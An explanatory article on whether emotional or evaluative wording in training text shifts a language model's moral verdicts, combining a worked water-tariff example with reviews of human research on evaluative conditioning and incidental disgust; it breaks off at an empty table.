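# How emotional and evaluative framing in training text affects a language model's moral judgements

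## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of existing text, most of it written by people. That text contains facts, but it also conveys its writers' opinions and moods, because people usually show how they feel about things they care about. *Evaluative framing* is wording that expresses approval, disapproval or emotion about a fact in addition to stating it. Researchers want to know whether evaluative framing in the text a model learns from changes its later *verdicts*, which are its judgements that something is right, wrong, fair or better than an alternative. *Carry-over* is the effect of framing on a verdict when the framing is irrelevant to the question.

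In an invented example, a town replaces its flat water charge with a tariff that charges each household £1 per cubic metre for the first ten cubic metres a month and £2 for each one after that. Two sets of articles report the change, with the same prices, starting date and council vote. One set describes the tariff as "welcome" and "splendid", and the other describes it as "wretched" and "dismal". Neither set mentions fairness. A developer trains one copy of a model on the approving articles and another copy on the disapproving ones, then asks each copy whether the town's water tariff is fair. If the answers differ, the adjectives caused the difference, because the articles were otherwise the same.

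### Why a model learns the tone along with the facts

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model sees the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training reduces is the *loss*:

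L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights and yₜ is the token at position t. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise over the training text. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds more as that probability falls, becoming very large near 0.

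One sentence in the disapproving set is "The council's wretched tariff charges £2 per cubic metre above ten." Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that training raises the probability of the figure 2 from 0.05 to 0.9 and the probability of "wretched" from 0.001 to 0.2. With natural logarithms, the first change lowers the loss by about 2.9 and the second by about 5.3. Every token's loss is added to the total in the same way, whether the token is part of a price or expresses a feeling, so a model that learned the prices and ignored the tone would have a higher loss than one that learned both.

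An author who calls the tariff wretched in the first line will probably call it dismal by the fifth, so a good guess about the author improves predictions for the rest of the article. This is a larger gain than predicting single adjectives. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, make this point about *personas*, which are kinds of speaker with typical views and a typical manner. A persona's views and manner stay consistent from one document to the next, so inferring the persona makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a short story in which David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David and Linda each want, and something about the story's author.

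None of this determines how the model will answer a question. It could learn that articles about this tariff tend to be hostile and still tell a user neutrally that the tariff has points for and against it. Experiments are needed to find out whether training a model to predict disapproval also makes it disapprove when it answers questions.

### When the model meets the articles

Developers train models in stages, and the tariff articles could be added at any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. *Midtraining* used 100 billion tokens that the developers had selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A stage on long documents followed. The result was a *base model*, which continues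 text but is not yet an assistant. *Post-training* turned the base model into an assistant using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which answers that meet some standard earn a reward.

The word "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a small dataset, sometimes no more than a hundred short passages, so using it to test the effects of framing takes little compute. Researchers often have another model write the training text, and the resulting articles, reports or stories are called *synthetic documents*.

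A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and put a few examples in the prompt, which is called *few-shot prompting*. Marks and colleagues mention an early use in which fourteen sample conversations were enough to make a base model behave as a rudimentary assistant. Pasting five of the disapproving articles above the question might well change the verdict on the tariff, but the loaded words would then be in the prompt when the model answered. After training, they are no longer there, so any remaining influence must come from the weights.

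### Three routes to a different verdict

Suppose the two trained copies disagree about the tariff. One explanation is that the tariff itself has acquired a *valence*, meaning a degree of positiveness or negativeness. Psychologists call a similar effect in people *evaluative conditioning*, in which people come to like a thing less after seeing it paired with something unpleasant. A neutral question can test this explanation. "Is the town's water tariff fair?" contains no loaded word, so a difference between the copies' answers has to come from what each of them learned. Asking the same question about the next town's tariff, which neither set of articles mentions, would show how far the valence has spread.

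But a model may also have learned what kind of person writes like this, and answer as that person. Marks and colleagues argue that one can predict the effect of training on a reply y to an input x by asking "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Someone who calls a water tariff wretched may also resent parking charges and distrust councils. A model that had taken on this persona would call the tariff unfair too, so the neutral question alone is not enough to distinguish persona from valence. Adding questions on unrelated subjects, such as police powers or museum fees, makes this possible, because the two copies should still agree on those if only the tariff's valence changed.

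*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) uses this test in its persona experiments and adds control questions that have little to do with ideology, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. If answers to the control questions shift as much as the other answers, training has probably changed how the model answers questions in general, which weakens the case that its outlook changed. The direction of a persona effect is also hard to predict, because approving words about a water tariff might come from an environmentalist or from the council's press office, and the two disagree on many issues.

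The last way framing could affect a model's judgements is through single words. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) note that people's moral writing is full of emotion, and suggest that models may absorb a statistical association between emotional cues and moral evaluations. Such a model can react to the word "wretched" in a question without having any settled attitude to the tariff, because it has learned that condemnation tends to follow that word. To test for this kind of association, Saim and Jiang reword the question. They put "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" before a situation, such as buying a puppy from a breeder, and compare the model's ratings of the act.

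A version of this test for the tariff articles would ask whether the library's new fee is fair, and then whether the library's wretched new fee is fair. Asking about a library fee keeps the tariff's own valence from affecting the result. A harsher answer to the loaded question would still prove little about the articles, because any model will have learned to associate loaded words with harsh verdicts in pretraining, where the two often appear together. To attribute the effect to the articles, a researcher would have to show that the gap between the model's answers to the two questions grew after training on them. All three routes could also operate at once, so a positive result on one test does not rule out the others.

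### When framing is evidence

A model can change its verdict after reading disapproving articles without making a mistake. Psychologists have debated the same issue in people for decades. A *framing effect* occurs when equivalent descriptions of the same thing lead to different judgements. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, describes a study in which people rated beef more highly when its label read "75% lean" rather than "25% fat". The usual view is that this is irrational because it violates *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgement.

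McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, dispute that view. Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. They are *information equivalent* only if a listener can learn nothing more from one than from the other. Speakers do not pick their words at random, so their choice between logically equivalent descriptions can tell a listener something more. In one experiment, participants read about a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive, then described its record to a manager. They were more likely to give the number of successes when the team was impressive. A listener who hears about successes can therefore reasonably infer that the speaker thinks well of the team.

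The same reasoning applies to the tariff. Perhaps the local reporters sat through the hearings and know of some harm that the articles do not list, for instance to large families who cannot cut their use. A disapproving article then multiplies the odds that such harm exists by

p(disapproval | harm) / p(disapproval | no harm).

If reporters write disapprovingly about 60% of harmful tariffs and 20% of harmless ones, the ratio is 3, and a reader who shifts towards "unfair" has reasoned well. If a researcher tossed a coin to decide which articles would be disapproving, both probabilities are one half, the ratio is 1, and the adjectives are no evidence about the tariff. The disapproval is *evaluative evidence* in the first case and irrelevant framing in the second. The words can be identical in both cases, and a model in training usually has no access to how they were chosen.

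So a shift in the coin-toss case may come from a habit that works fairly well on ordinary journalism. McKenzie and colleagues borrow the psychologist David Funder's distinction between an *error*, which violates a norm in an artificial task, and a *mistake*, which is a bad judgement in real life. An error in the laboratory does not establish a mistake outside it. This distinction may not offer much reassurance about language models, because journalists copy one another and some people are paid to write enthusiastically. A thousand disapproving articles amount to a thousand opinions only if each writer judged independently, but every copy adds to the training loss again unless the developers remove duplicates.

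Skill at detecting an author's attitude does not guarantee accuracy either. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,593 people, some of whom read that girls do just as well as boys at mathematics. The sentence affirms equality but treats boys as the standard. People who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to conclude that the group treated as the standard had more natural skill, even though they had just read that the results were equal. When a stereotype was involved, the effect was weaker among people who named the sentences as an influence on their judgement, which suggests that a reader can notice an implication and reject it. A model could in principle do the same with the hostile tariff articles.

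A model has to learn morality from somewhere, which is another reason not to treat every influence of evaluative text as contamination. Words such as "cruel" and "betrayal" both describe an act and condemn it, and a corpus without such words would record the events of human history but very little of what people thought was wrong with them. Minder and colleagues used evaluative text deliberately, inserting short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents and training with the ordinary next-token loss. After identical post-training, the models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, whereas the comparison models ranked learning and creativity highest. The reflections contain arguments from explicit principles, so the experiment is evidence that evaluative content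 teaches values, but it doesn't show how much tone alone could teach.

### The strict test

A test of carry-over in the narrow sense has to hold the facts constant, vary the framing and measure the verdict. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a morally sensitive model should pick out substantially the same morally important features in two prompts that share the same morally relevant structure. Similarly, in the carry-over test, two sets of training articles with the same morally relevant content should leave a model with the same verdict on the tariff, provided that the adjectives were assigned to the sets at random.

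It is hard to change the emotional wording of a passage without also changing the facts. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) built pairs of short passages about animals that were meant to differ in one feature of the wording. In a pair meant to vary only emotion words, the animal is "trembling" and "frightened" in one passage and "motionless" in the other. A trembling animal is not motionless, so the facts differ too. The tariff articles could have the same problem. "Wretched" expresses a feeling, but "crippling" implies that households cannot pay. A useful check is whether two readers, each believing one version, could disagree about anything other than the author's opinion.

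The measurement needs as much care. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, survey two main methods, which are to read the answer that the model writes and to compare the probabilities that it gives to fixed answers, and they warn that different methods can yield different results. Brazilek and Dunn use probabilities. For each of two prepared answers they compute the average log-probability per token,

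(1/n) Σₜ log p(wₜ | prompt, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, and subtract one average from the other. Their paired answers share most of their subject vocabulary, and this matters. A copy trained on the disapproving articles will find "wretched" more probable almost anywhere. If only the "unfair" answer contained that word, its score would rise without any change of judgement.

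Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to training. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case while preserving its moral content. An experimenter would therefore put the tariff question in several neutral wordings, repeat the training from different random starting points, and count a difference between the copies only if it exceeds the variation across wordings and training runs. A third copy, trained on articles with no evaluative adjectives, would show whether the approving words raised the verdict or the disapproving words lowered it.

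## People: how pairing changes what they like

Psychologists began running simpler versions of the tariff experiment on people in the 1950s. These versions replace the tariff with a neutral item and the adjectives with pleasant or unpleasant items.

A typical study of evaluative conditioning starts with two things that participants neither like nor dislike, such as unfamiliar brands of soda. The researcher repeatedly shows one brand alongside something participants already like, such as a picture of puppies, and the other alongside something they dislike, such as a picture of a cockroach. Participants then rate each brand on its own. If the researcher swapped the brands' roles for half of the participants, and participants prefer whichever brand appeared with the puppies, the pairing must have caused the preference, because the brands themselves cannot explain it. Psychologists call each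 brand a *conditioned stimulus* and each picture an *unconditioned stimulus*, terms borrowed from Pavlov's research on conditioning.

### From nationality names to cartoon creatures

Jones, Olson and Fazio, in *Evaluative Conditioning*, describe one of the earliest demonstrations, which Staats and Staats published in 1958. Participants believed they were learning words by sight and by sound at the same time. Names of nationalities appeared on a screen, and about a second after each name the experimenter read a word aloud. Most of the spoken words were neutral, such as "chair" and "twelve". But either Dutch or Swedish always came with positive words, such as "gift" and "happy", and the other with negative words, such as "bitter" and "failure". No spoken word occurred twice, so the only consistent pattern was whether the words were positive or negative. Participants later rated the nationality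 that had come with positive words as more pleasant.

Participants may simply have noticed the pattern, guessed what the experimenter hoped to find, and answered accordingly. Olson and Fazio (2002), in *Implicit Acquisition and Manifestation of Classically Conditioned Attitudes*, describe strong support for this suspicion from a critic, Page, who asked some participants in a typical conditioning experiment to give ratings opposite to those the experimenter expected. They did so, which means they knew both the pairings and the hypothesis.

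In 1970 Zanna, Kiesler and Pilkonis reduced this risk by having a second experimenter collect the ratings in what looked like a separate study. Participants had learned that one word, such as "light", signalled the start of an electric shock and another, such as "dark", signalled its end. They came to rate the starting word less favourably than a control group did, and the ending word more favourably. Jones and colleagues point out that this procedure shares little with Staats and Staats's except the pairing. People have good reason to learn what predicts a shock, but no such reason to learn what predicts the word "failure" in a long list. Jones and colleagues therefore define evaluative conditioning as an effect and allow that several mental processes could produce it.

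Olson and Fazio designed their *surveillance task*, first published in 2001, to stop participants from noticing the pairings. Participants play a security guard watching a screen. Words and pictures appear for a second and a half each, and participants press a button whenever they see a particular cartoon creature. Two other creatures, both lesser-known Pokémon, appear among the distractions. One appears 20 times with positive words or pictures, such as "exciting" or a hot fudge sundae, and the other 20 times with negative ones, such as "awful" or a cockroach. In their first experiment, participants rated the creature paired with positive items more favourably than the other, but did no better than chance at recognising which items had appeared together.

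Their second experiment added the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort items when two categories share a response key. Participants were faster when the positively paired creature shared a key with pleasant words. Psychologists call such tests *implicit measures* because researchers infer an attitude from speed or errors without asking about it. Even this test might have prompted participants to consider whether they liked the creatures, so in 2002 Olson and Fazio flashed the creatures too briefly to be seen, just before adjectives that participants had to classify as positive or negative. The 55 women in the analysis responded faster when the adjective and the items earlier paired with the creature were both positive or both negative.

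### How large the effect is

*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.58. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so pairing shifted liking by about half a standard deviation.

Effect sizes varied widely around that average. Hofmann and colleagues attributed about 70% of the variance to real differences between studies, and the rest to sampling error. Effects were larger when participants were more aware of the pairings, when the pleasant or unpleasant items stayed visible long enough for conscious perception, and when participants reported their liking directly instead of completing implicit measures. They were also larger straight after learning than after *extinction*, in which the neutral item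 appears repeatedly without the pleasant or unpleasant one.

Researchers who run these experiments have often found the effect less dependable than an average of 0.52 suggests. Jones and colleagues call it "seemingly ephemeral" in their own laboratories, and quote De Houwer, Baeyens and Field (2005), who wrote that it is "certainly not a robust research finding". A meta-analysis can only average the results that researchers make available, and disappointing results often go unpublished. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, found signs of selective publication in 23 published studies that used Olson and Fazio's procedure. The average effect was 0.20, but the less precise studies reported larger effects, and a statistical correction for selective publication reduced the average to 0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero.

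### The replication and the question of awareness

Moran and colleagues then repeated the surveillance task with 1,478 students in 12 laboratories, after registering their analysis plan. Olson and Fazio advised on the design and approved the protocol, and Olson's laboratory was one of the twelve. Participants repeatedly chose one creature from a pair, which gave each person a preference score from −10 to +10. The researchers used the average score and its standard deviation to calculate an effect size called g, which is similar to d. To test whether the effect would appear in people who had not noticed the pairings, they excluded those who had, using four different criteria.

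| Participants whom the researchers excluded as aware | Participants left | Effect g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Those who described both pairings correctly in answer to open questions (Olson and Fazio's criterion) | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| Those who mentioned any systematic pairing in answer to the same questions | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Those who said yes when asked whether one creature had always come with positive items and another with negative ones | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
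| Those who said yes and also identified both creatures correctly | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |

The yes-or-no question came from *Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies* (Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek, 2010). Only the original criterion produced a statistically significant effect. At g = 0.12, it was less than half the 0.27 that Olson and Fazio found in 2001. If preference scores followed a bell curve, an effect of this size would mean that about 55 people in 100 leaned towards the positively paired creature, against 50 by chance. A study would need 547 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

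Olson and Fazio called the result an "unqualified replication". The effect was in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories, and the four estimates did not differ significantly from one another. They also argued that the other criteria can exclude people who never noticed the pairings. Such a person, when asked which creature came with pleasant pictures, may guess the one they like and be right.

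Several members of the replication team disagreed and reanalysed the data. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, note that the original criterion counted 333 partly aware people as unaware. These people had noticed only one of the two pairings, or had noticed both but mixed up the creatures. When the researchers excluded everyone whom any of the four criteria classified as aware, 665 people remained and the effect was 0.00, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10. The criteria often classified the same person differently, so this strict rule probably removed some people who had noticed nothing. Kurdi and colleagues accepted this because the disputed claim concerns people with no awareness.

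On this evidence, pairing that participants don't notice has at most a very small effect on liking in the surveillance task. Among participants who did notice, the effect was between 0.24 and 0.37, depending on the criterion. The instructions directed their attention elsewhere, so pairing can change what people like while they are busy with another task.

### Two explanations

*Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (Gawronski and Bodenhausen, 2018) argues that two kinds of learning contribute to the effect. In *associative learning*, two things a person repeatedly encounters together become linked in memory, so that thinking of one brings the other to mind. The link forms regardless of how the two are related or whether the person believes what they have been told about the relation. For example, aspirin becomes linked to headaches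 even though it relieves them. In *propositional learning*, the person forms an idea of how the two things are related, such as "aspirin reduces headaches", and the result depends on whether they think it is true.

Their model lets both kinds of learning operate at once and stores the results in a single network. They expect the automatic links to show most clearly in spontaneous reactions, which implicit measures are meant to capture, and beliefs to have more influence on considered answers. They also distinguish two forms of link. A person who always sees a soda with the same celebrity may link the soda to the celebrity, and should then like the soda less after a scandal involving the celebrity. If the soda appears with many different pleasant things, the person may link it directly to the good feeling, and coming to dislike any one of those things should not change how much they like the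 soda. The spoken words in Staats and Staats's experiment were varied in this way, as are the adjectives in the tariff articles.

De Houwer rejects automatic links altogether. In his view, pairings "can influence liking only after a proposition has been formed" about how the two things are related (quoted in Kurdi and Banaji, *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*). A proposition is a belief that can be true or false, such as "this brand always appears with pleasant pictures". Kurdi and Banaji explain that, on this view, people can form a proposition from a single sentence, without repetition. Once formed, it can affect their reactions automatically, so a fast response on an implicit measure does not by itself point to an automatic link.

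### When the relation reverses the pairing

The two explanations make the same prediction when a soda merely appears beside puppies, but different predictions when the relation between two things implies the opposite of what their pairing suggests. In "The tariff ended years of wretched shortages", the tariff appears near a disapproving word but has a good effect. An automatic link between the tariff and "wretched" should make a reader like the tariff less, whereas the belief that it ended the shortages should make the reader like it more.

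Béna, Mauclet and Corneille (2022) review experiments with this structure in *Does Co-Occurrence Information Influence Evaluations Beyond Relational Meaning*. In one, published by Moran and co-workers in 2013, participants met alien creatures that started or stopped either a pleasant melody or a human scream. When asked directly, participants preferred the aliens that stopped a scream to those that stopped a melody, consistent with what the aliens did to the sounds. On the Implicit Association Test, the same people showed the opposite preference, which matched the sounds the aliens were paired with. Even participants who later remembered correctly what each alien did showed this reversal.

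The pattern fits Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model well but has been hard to reproduce. Several later studies found no effect of pairing beyond that of the relation. Even where the effect appears, a direct question and a speeded test differ in many ways. Béna and colleagues note that people under time pressure may recall that an alien and a scream went together but not what the alien did to the scream. That would be a failure of memory while answering, which is compatible with De Houwer's account.

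Other researchers avoid comparing two tasks by fitting a statistical model to the answers on one. Participants see fictional medicines that cause or prevent good or bad health outcomes, and then judge each medicine positive or negative. In the version by Heycke and Gawronski (2020), the relation determines the answer with probability R. If it does not, the pairing determines the answer with probability C. If neither does, the participant guesses "positive" with probability B. The probability of a positive answer is therefore

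R + (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

for a medicine that causes a good outcome, and

R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B

for a medicine that prevents a bad one. The relation favours both medicines, but only the first appeared with something good, and the difference between the two probabilities is (1 − R)C. With invented values of 0.6 for R, 0.2 for C and 0.5 for B, participants would judge the first medicine positive 84% of the time and the second 76% of the time.

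Most studies that fitted such models found C above zero, so pairing seemed to matter in addition to meaning. But C may partly reflect mistakes. A participant who misremembers "prevents" as "causes" will give the answer that the pairing predicts, with no automatic link involved. The model also assumes that each answer comes from either pairing or meaning, so it cannot show whether a person feels the influence of both at once.

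Béna and colleagues tested directly for mixed feelings in four preregistered experiments. If pairing and meaning both affect people, they should feel more torn about a medicine that prevents an illness than about one that causes it. In all four experiments, participants reported more ambivalence when the pairing and the relation implied opposite evaluations. In three of them, participants' computer mouse movements towards an answer also showed more conflict. The researchers could restrict these analyses to items that participants had answered correctly, to reduce the problem of mistakes.

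The fourth experiment is the closest to reading, because participants only read descriptions of which nonsense-named characters loved or loathed which animals and never saw the characters and animals together. They still reported mixed feelings, but their mouse movements no longer showed any. Someone who holds De Houwer's view could answer that these readers had two beliefs with different implications, that a character loathes an animal and that the animal is lovely. The experiments suggest that wording can matter even when meaning does not change much. Béna and colleagues suggest, for example, that "vaccination prevents respiratory complications" may be a less effective message than "vaccination keeps lungs safe".

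### Pairings compared with plain statements

In experiments published in 2017, Kurdi and Banaji showed some participants members of unfamiliar groups together with pleasant or unpleasant images. Others only read that such pairings were coming. Attitudes on the implicit measure changed more in the people who had only read the statement, and reading it and then seeing the pairings never worked significantly better than the statement alone. If automatic links formed gradually through experience, the statement should have had less effect than the pairings.

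Kurdi and Banaji's later studies, with 5,317 participants in total, examined what people learn from the pairings themselves. Showing 24 pairings had no more effect than showing four. This fits poorly with theories in which links strengthen with each repetition, though the wider evidence on repetition is mixed. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite work by Baeyens and colleagues in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20. That work measured liking through direct ratings, whereas Kurdi and Banaji used an implicit test, which should be more sensitive to repetition if associative theories are right.

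Kurdi and Banaji also told some participants that the pairings revealed something about the groups and others that they did not, which affected how much the participants learned. The two conditions resemble, respectively, a reporter who disapproves of the tariff for a reason and a researcher who assigns the disapproval by tossing a coin. People seem to consider, to some extent, whether a pairing is evidence, which suggests that beliefs contribute even to learning from repetition alone.

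In one result, however, the effect of statements faded within a single session of testing, while the effect of pairings held steady throughout the session and after a 15-minute delay. De Houwer's account would have to explain why statements and pairings produce attitudes that last for different lengths of time if both lead to the same belief. But 15 minutes is a short delay, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger after a month.

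### Liking without memory

Evidence that people's likes change when they don't know about a pairing would seriously challenge De Houwer's account. The replication of the surveillance task could not settle whether this happens, because people answered questions about the pairings afterwards. Someone may notice a pairing, come to like the creature because of it, and then forget the pairing before being questioned.

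One solution is to make the pairing almost impossible to notice. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences*, showed participants drawings of cars while playing pleasant or unpleasant sounds. Some cars stayed on the screen for a second and others for 17 milliseconds. Participants picked the briefly shown car out of eight options 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so they had taken in a little information about it. In the first two experiments, pairing changed how much participants liked the cars shown for a second but had no detectable effect for the brief ones. A third, preregistered experiment gave some indication of an effect at 20 milliseconds.

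Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, asked participants about their memory at the moment of judgement. Each item came with two sets of buttons, both labelled "pleasant" and "unpleasant". If participants felt they remembered what had accompanied the item, they used one set to report whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. Otherwise, they used the other set to say how they felt about the item itself. An earlier method, which used one set of buttons for both kinds of answer and separated them with a statistical model, had suggested a small effect without memory. With separate buttons, Stahl and colleagues found no support for changes in liking without a feeling of remembering.

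Their experiments also showed that people's feelings about an item can bias what they report remembering, and not only when they are unsure of their memory. Someone whose liking for an item had changed without their knowing why might "remember" that it had been paired with something pleasant, and so use the memory buttons. These cases would then be missing from the group where Stahl and colleagues were looking for them.

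Blessing, Zöllig and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients*, also tested pairing in people with impaired memory. They showed 15 patients three neutral faces, ten times each. A face the patient liked followed one, a face the patient disliked followed another, and a neutral face followed the third. On a nine-point scale, the patients' average rating of the face paired with the liked one rose from 4.9 to 6.6, and their average rating of the face paired with the disliked one fell from 5.1 to 4.0. When asked afterwards to match the paired faces, the patients were right 24% of the time, no better than chance.

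These are large shifts, but the 14 healthy people in the comparison group showed no significant effect, and it is odd for a basic form of learning to work only in patients. An effect did appear in the healthy group when the researchers excluded two people whose ratings had moved strongly in the wrong direction. Blessing and colleagues call their finding preliminary. The patients may also have noticed the pairings at the time and forgotten them before the matching test. The result would then show that a liking can outlast the memory of its cause, which is compatible with both explanations.

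In earlier studies, Blessing's group found something similar with verbal material. They gave dementia patients fictional biographies that described people in photographs as having good or bad traits. The patients' ratings of the faces changed to match the biographies, although they could not recall the biographies or recognise the photographs above chance. Because the researchers told the patients outright whom each biography described, propositional learning could explain the change.

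### From people to networks

Kurdi and Banaji give neural networks, which include language models, as an example of the associative approach, in which prediction errors gradually adjust stored associations over many experiences. This also fairly describes how training reduces a language model's loss. If learning involved nothing more, we would expect a model trained on "The tariff ended years of wretched shortages" to become a little more hostile to the tariff, even though the sentence credits the tariff with ending the shortages.

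A system that learns by small adjustments can still come to represent relations. Kurdi and Banaji add that neural networks can approximate any function, and so could implement the kind of inference that propositional theories describe. Gawronski and Bodenhausen say that networks with several layers can represent that aspirin relieves headaches, as well as that the two go together. They leave open whether exposure to such a statement also creates a direct link between aspirin and headaches. The same question arises for a language model, and the experiments on people cannot answer it.

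Kolling and colleagues (2025) studied associative learning in six language models by adapting a task from cognitive neuroscience. The models learned pairs of items from the prompt while their weights stayed fixed. After learning, items that had been moderately similar became more distinct in the models' internal representations, especially when the associated items overlapped more with the broader vocabulary. Pairing can therefore change how a model represents an item, but the study did not measure whether it also changes how favourably the model judges that item.

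## People: whether irrelevant emotion changes moral verdicts

The conditioning experiments measured liking, so they don't show whether a feeling unrelated to the merits of a case can change a moral verdict on it. A resident could come to dislike the water tariff after reading hostile articles and still think it fair. Psychologists have mostly tested this by making people feel disgusted and then asking them to judge an unrelated act. In a smaller group of studies, researchers give people emotional information about a stranger, sometimes from a source they distrust, and later ask what they think of that stranger.

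### How a feeling could become a verdict

The *affect-as-information* hypothesis (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) holds that people treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. This is often sensible. If a man feels uneasy while reading a contract, the contract is probably the cause. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scents of right and wrong* that people may attribute a feeling to the wrong thing, especially when they haven't noticed its real source. A resident who reads about the tariff in a room with bad drains could mistake disgust at the smell for disapproval of the tariff. On this hypothesis, the mistake should become less likely once the resident notices the drains.

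Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated moral psychology before Jonathan Haidt's, thought that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning. In Haidt's *social intuitionist model* (2001), an intuition, often an emotional one, causes the judgement, and reasoning mostly supplies justifications afterwards. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, quote his example of a person who feels "a quick flash of revulsion at the thought of incest" and so knows that it is wrong. If verdicts arise this way, revulsion from some other source should make them harsher. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, points out that Haidt later described intuition and reasoning as two kinds of cognition, neither of which always involves emotion, so weak effects of disgust would count less against the later version.

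Researchers chose to study disgust because it can arise when nobody is to blame, as with rotting food, whereas anger usually implies that someone has done wrong. They have tested whether disgust makes people judge a wrong act more harshly (*amplification*) and whether it makes people condemn an act they would otherwise accept (*moralisation*, a stronger claim).

### Disgust at an arbitrary word

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 highly hypnotisable people. They told half of them to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read the word "take", and the other half to feel it whenever they read "often". Participants then read six stories about wrongdoing, each of which had two versions with the same meaning. In one story, a congressman either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it. Each participant's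 trigger word appeared in three of the six stories they read.

This design is stricter than adding an emotion word to a moral question, as Saim and Jiang did with language models, because the trigger words "take" and "often" carry no information about the act. Wheatley and Haidt analysed the 45 participants who could not remember the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, these participants rated the wrongness of the acts at 73.9 when the trigger word was present and 64.7 when it was absent.

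In a second experiment, with 63 participants in the analysis, the gap was smaller (73.4 with the trigger word and 69.6 without it) and was significant on one statistical test but not another. The disgust had no significant effect on ratings of related matters, such as approval of shopping malls, so a generally bad mood is an unlikely explanation. Wheatley and Haidt also added a story with no wrongdoing, about a student named Dan who picks discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. Dan's average wrongness rating was 2.7 without the trigger word and 14.0 with it. Some participants made up reasons for their suspicion, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

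May thinks many philosophers and psychologists are wrong to cite Dan's story as evidence that disgust alone can make people condemn an innocent act. A rating of 14 out of 100 is near the "not at all morally wrong" end of the scale, so the typical disgusted participant seems to have thought that Dan did nothing wrong. The effect on wrongness ratings was also statistically significant for only two of the six stories in the first experiment and one of the seven, Dan's, in the second. These objections remove most of the support for moralisation but don't refute amplification.

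### Bad smells and dirty desks

*Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments that induced disgust without hypnosis. Participants judged moral transgressions near a foul smell, at a filthy desk, after recalling a disgusting experience, or after watching a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. The smell made participants' verdicts harsher, whereas the other three methods did so only among participants who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In a pilot study, putting their arms into a disgusting goo did not change participants' verdicts. Schnall and colleagues suggested that the goo was too obvious a source of disgust for participants to mistake the feeling for a reaction to the transgressions. This explanation fits the affect-as-information hypothesis, but it was devised after the null result, so it is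 weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

Landy and Goodwin also object that these procedures may provoke disapproval as well as disgust. Someone who has to work at a greasy desk may resent the experimenter, and someone watching the film may disapprove of the addict. If that disapproval makes later verdicts harsher, one moral judgement has influenced another, and disgust may have had no effect.

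Unpleasant feelings other than disgust may make moral verdicts harsher. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), participants judged offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water gave the harshest verdicts.

### Fifty experiments together

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, on whether irrelevant disgust makes moral verdicts harsher. They expressed each result as an effect size, d, which is positive when disgusted participants gave harsher verdicts.

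| Experiments | Average effect d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
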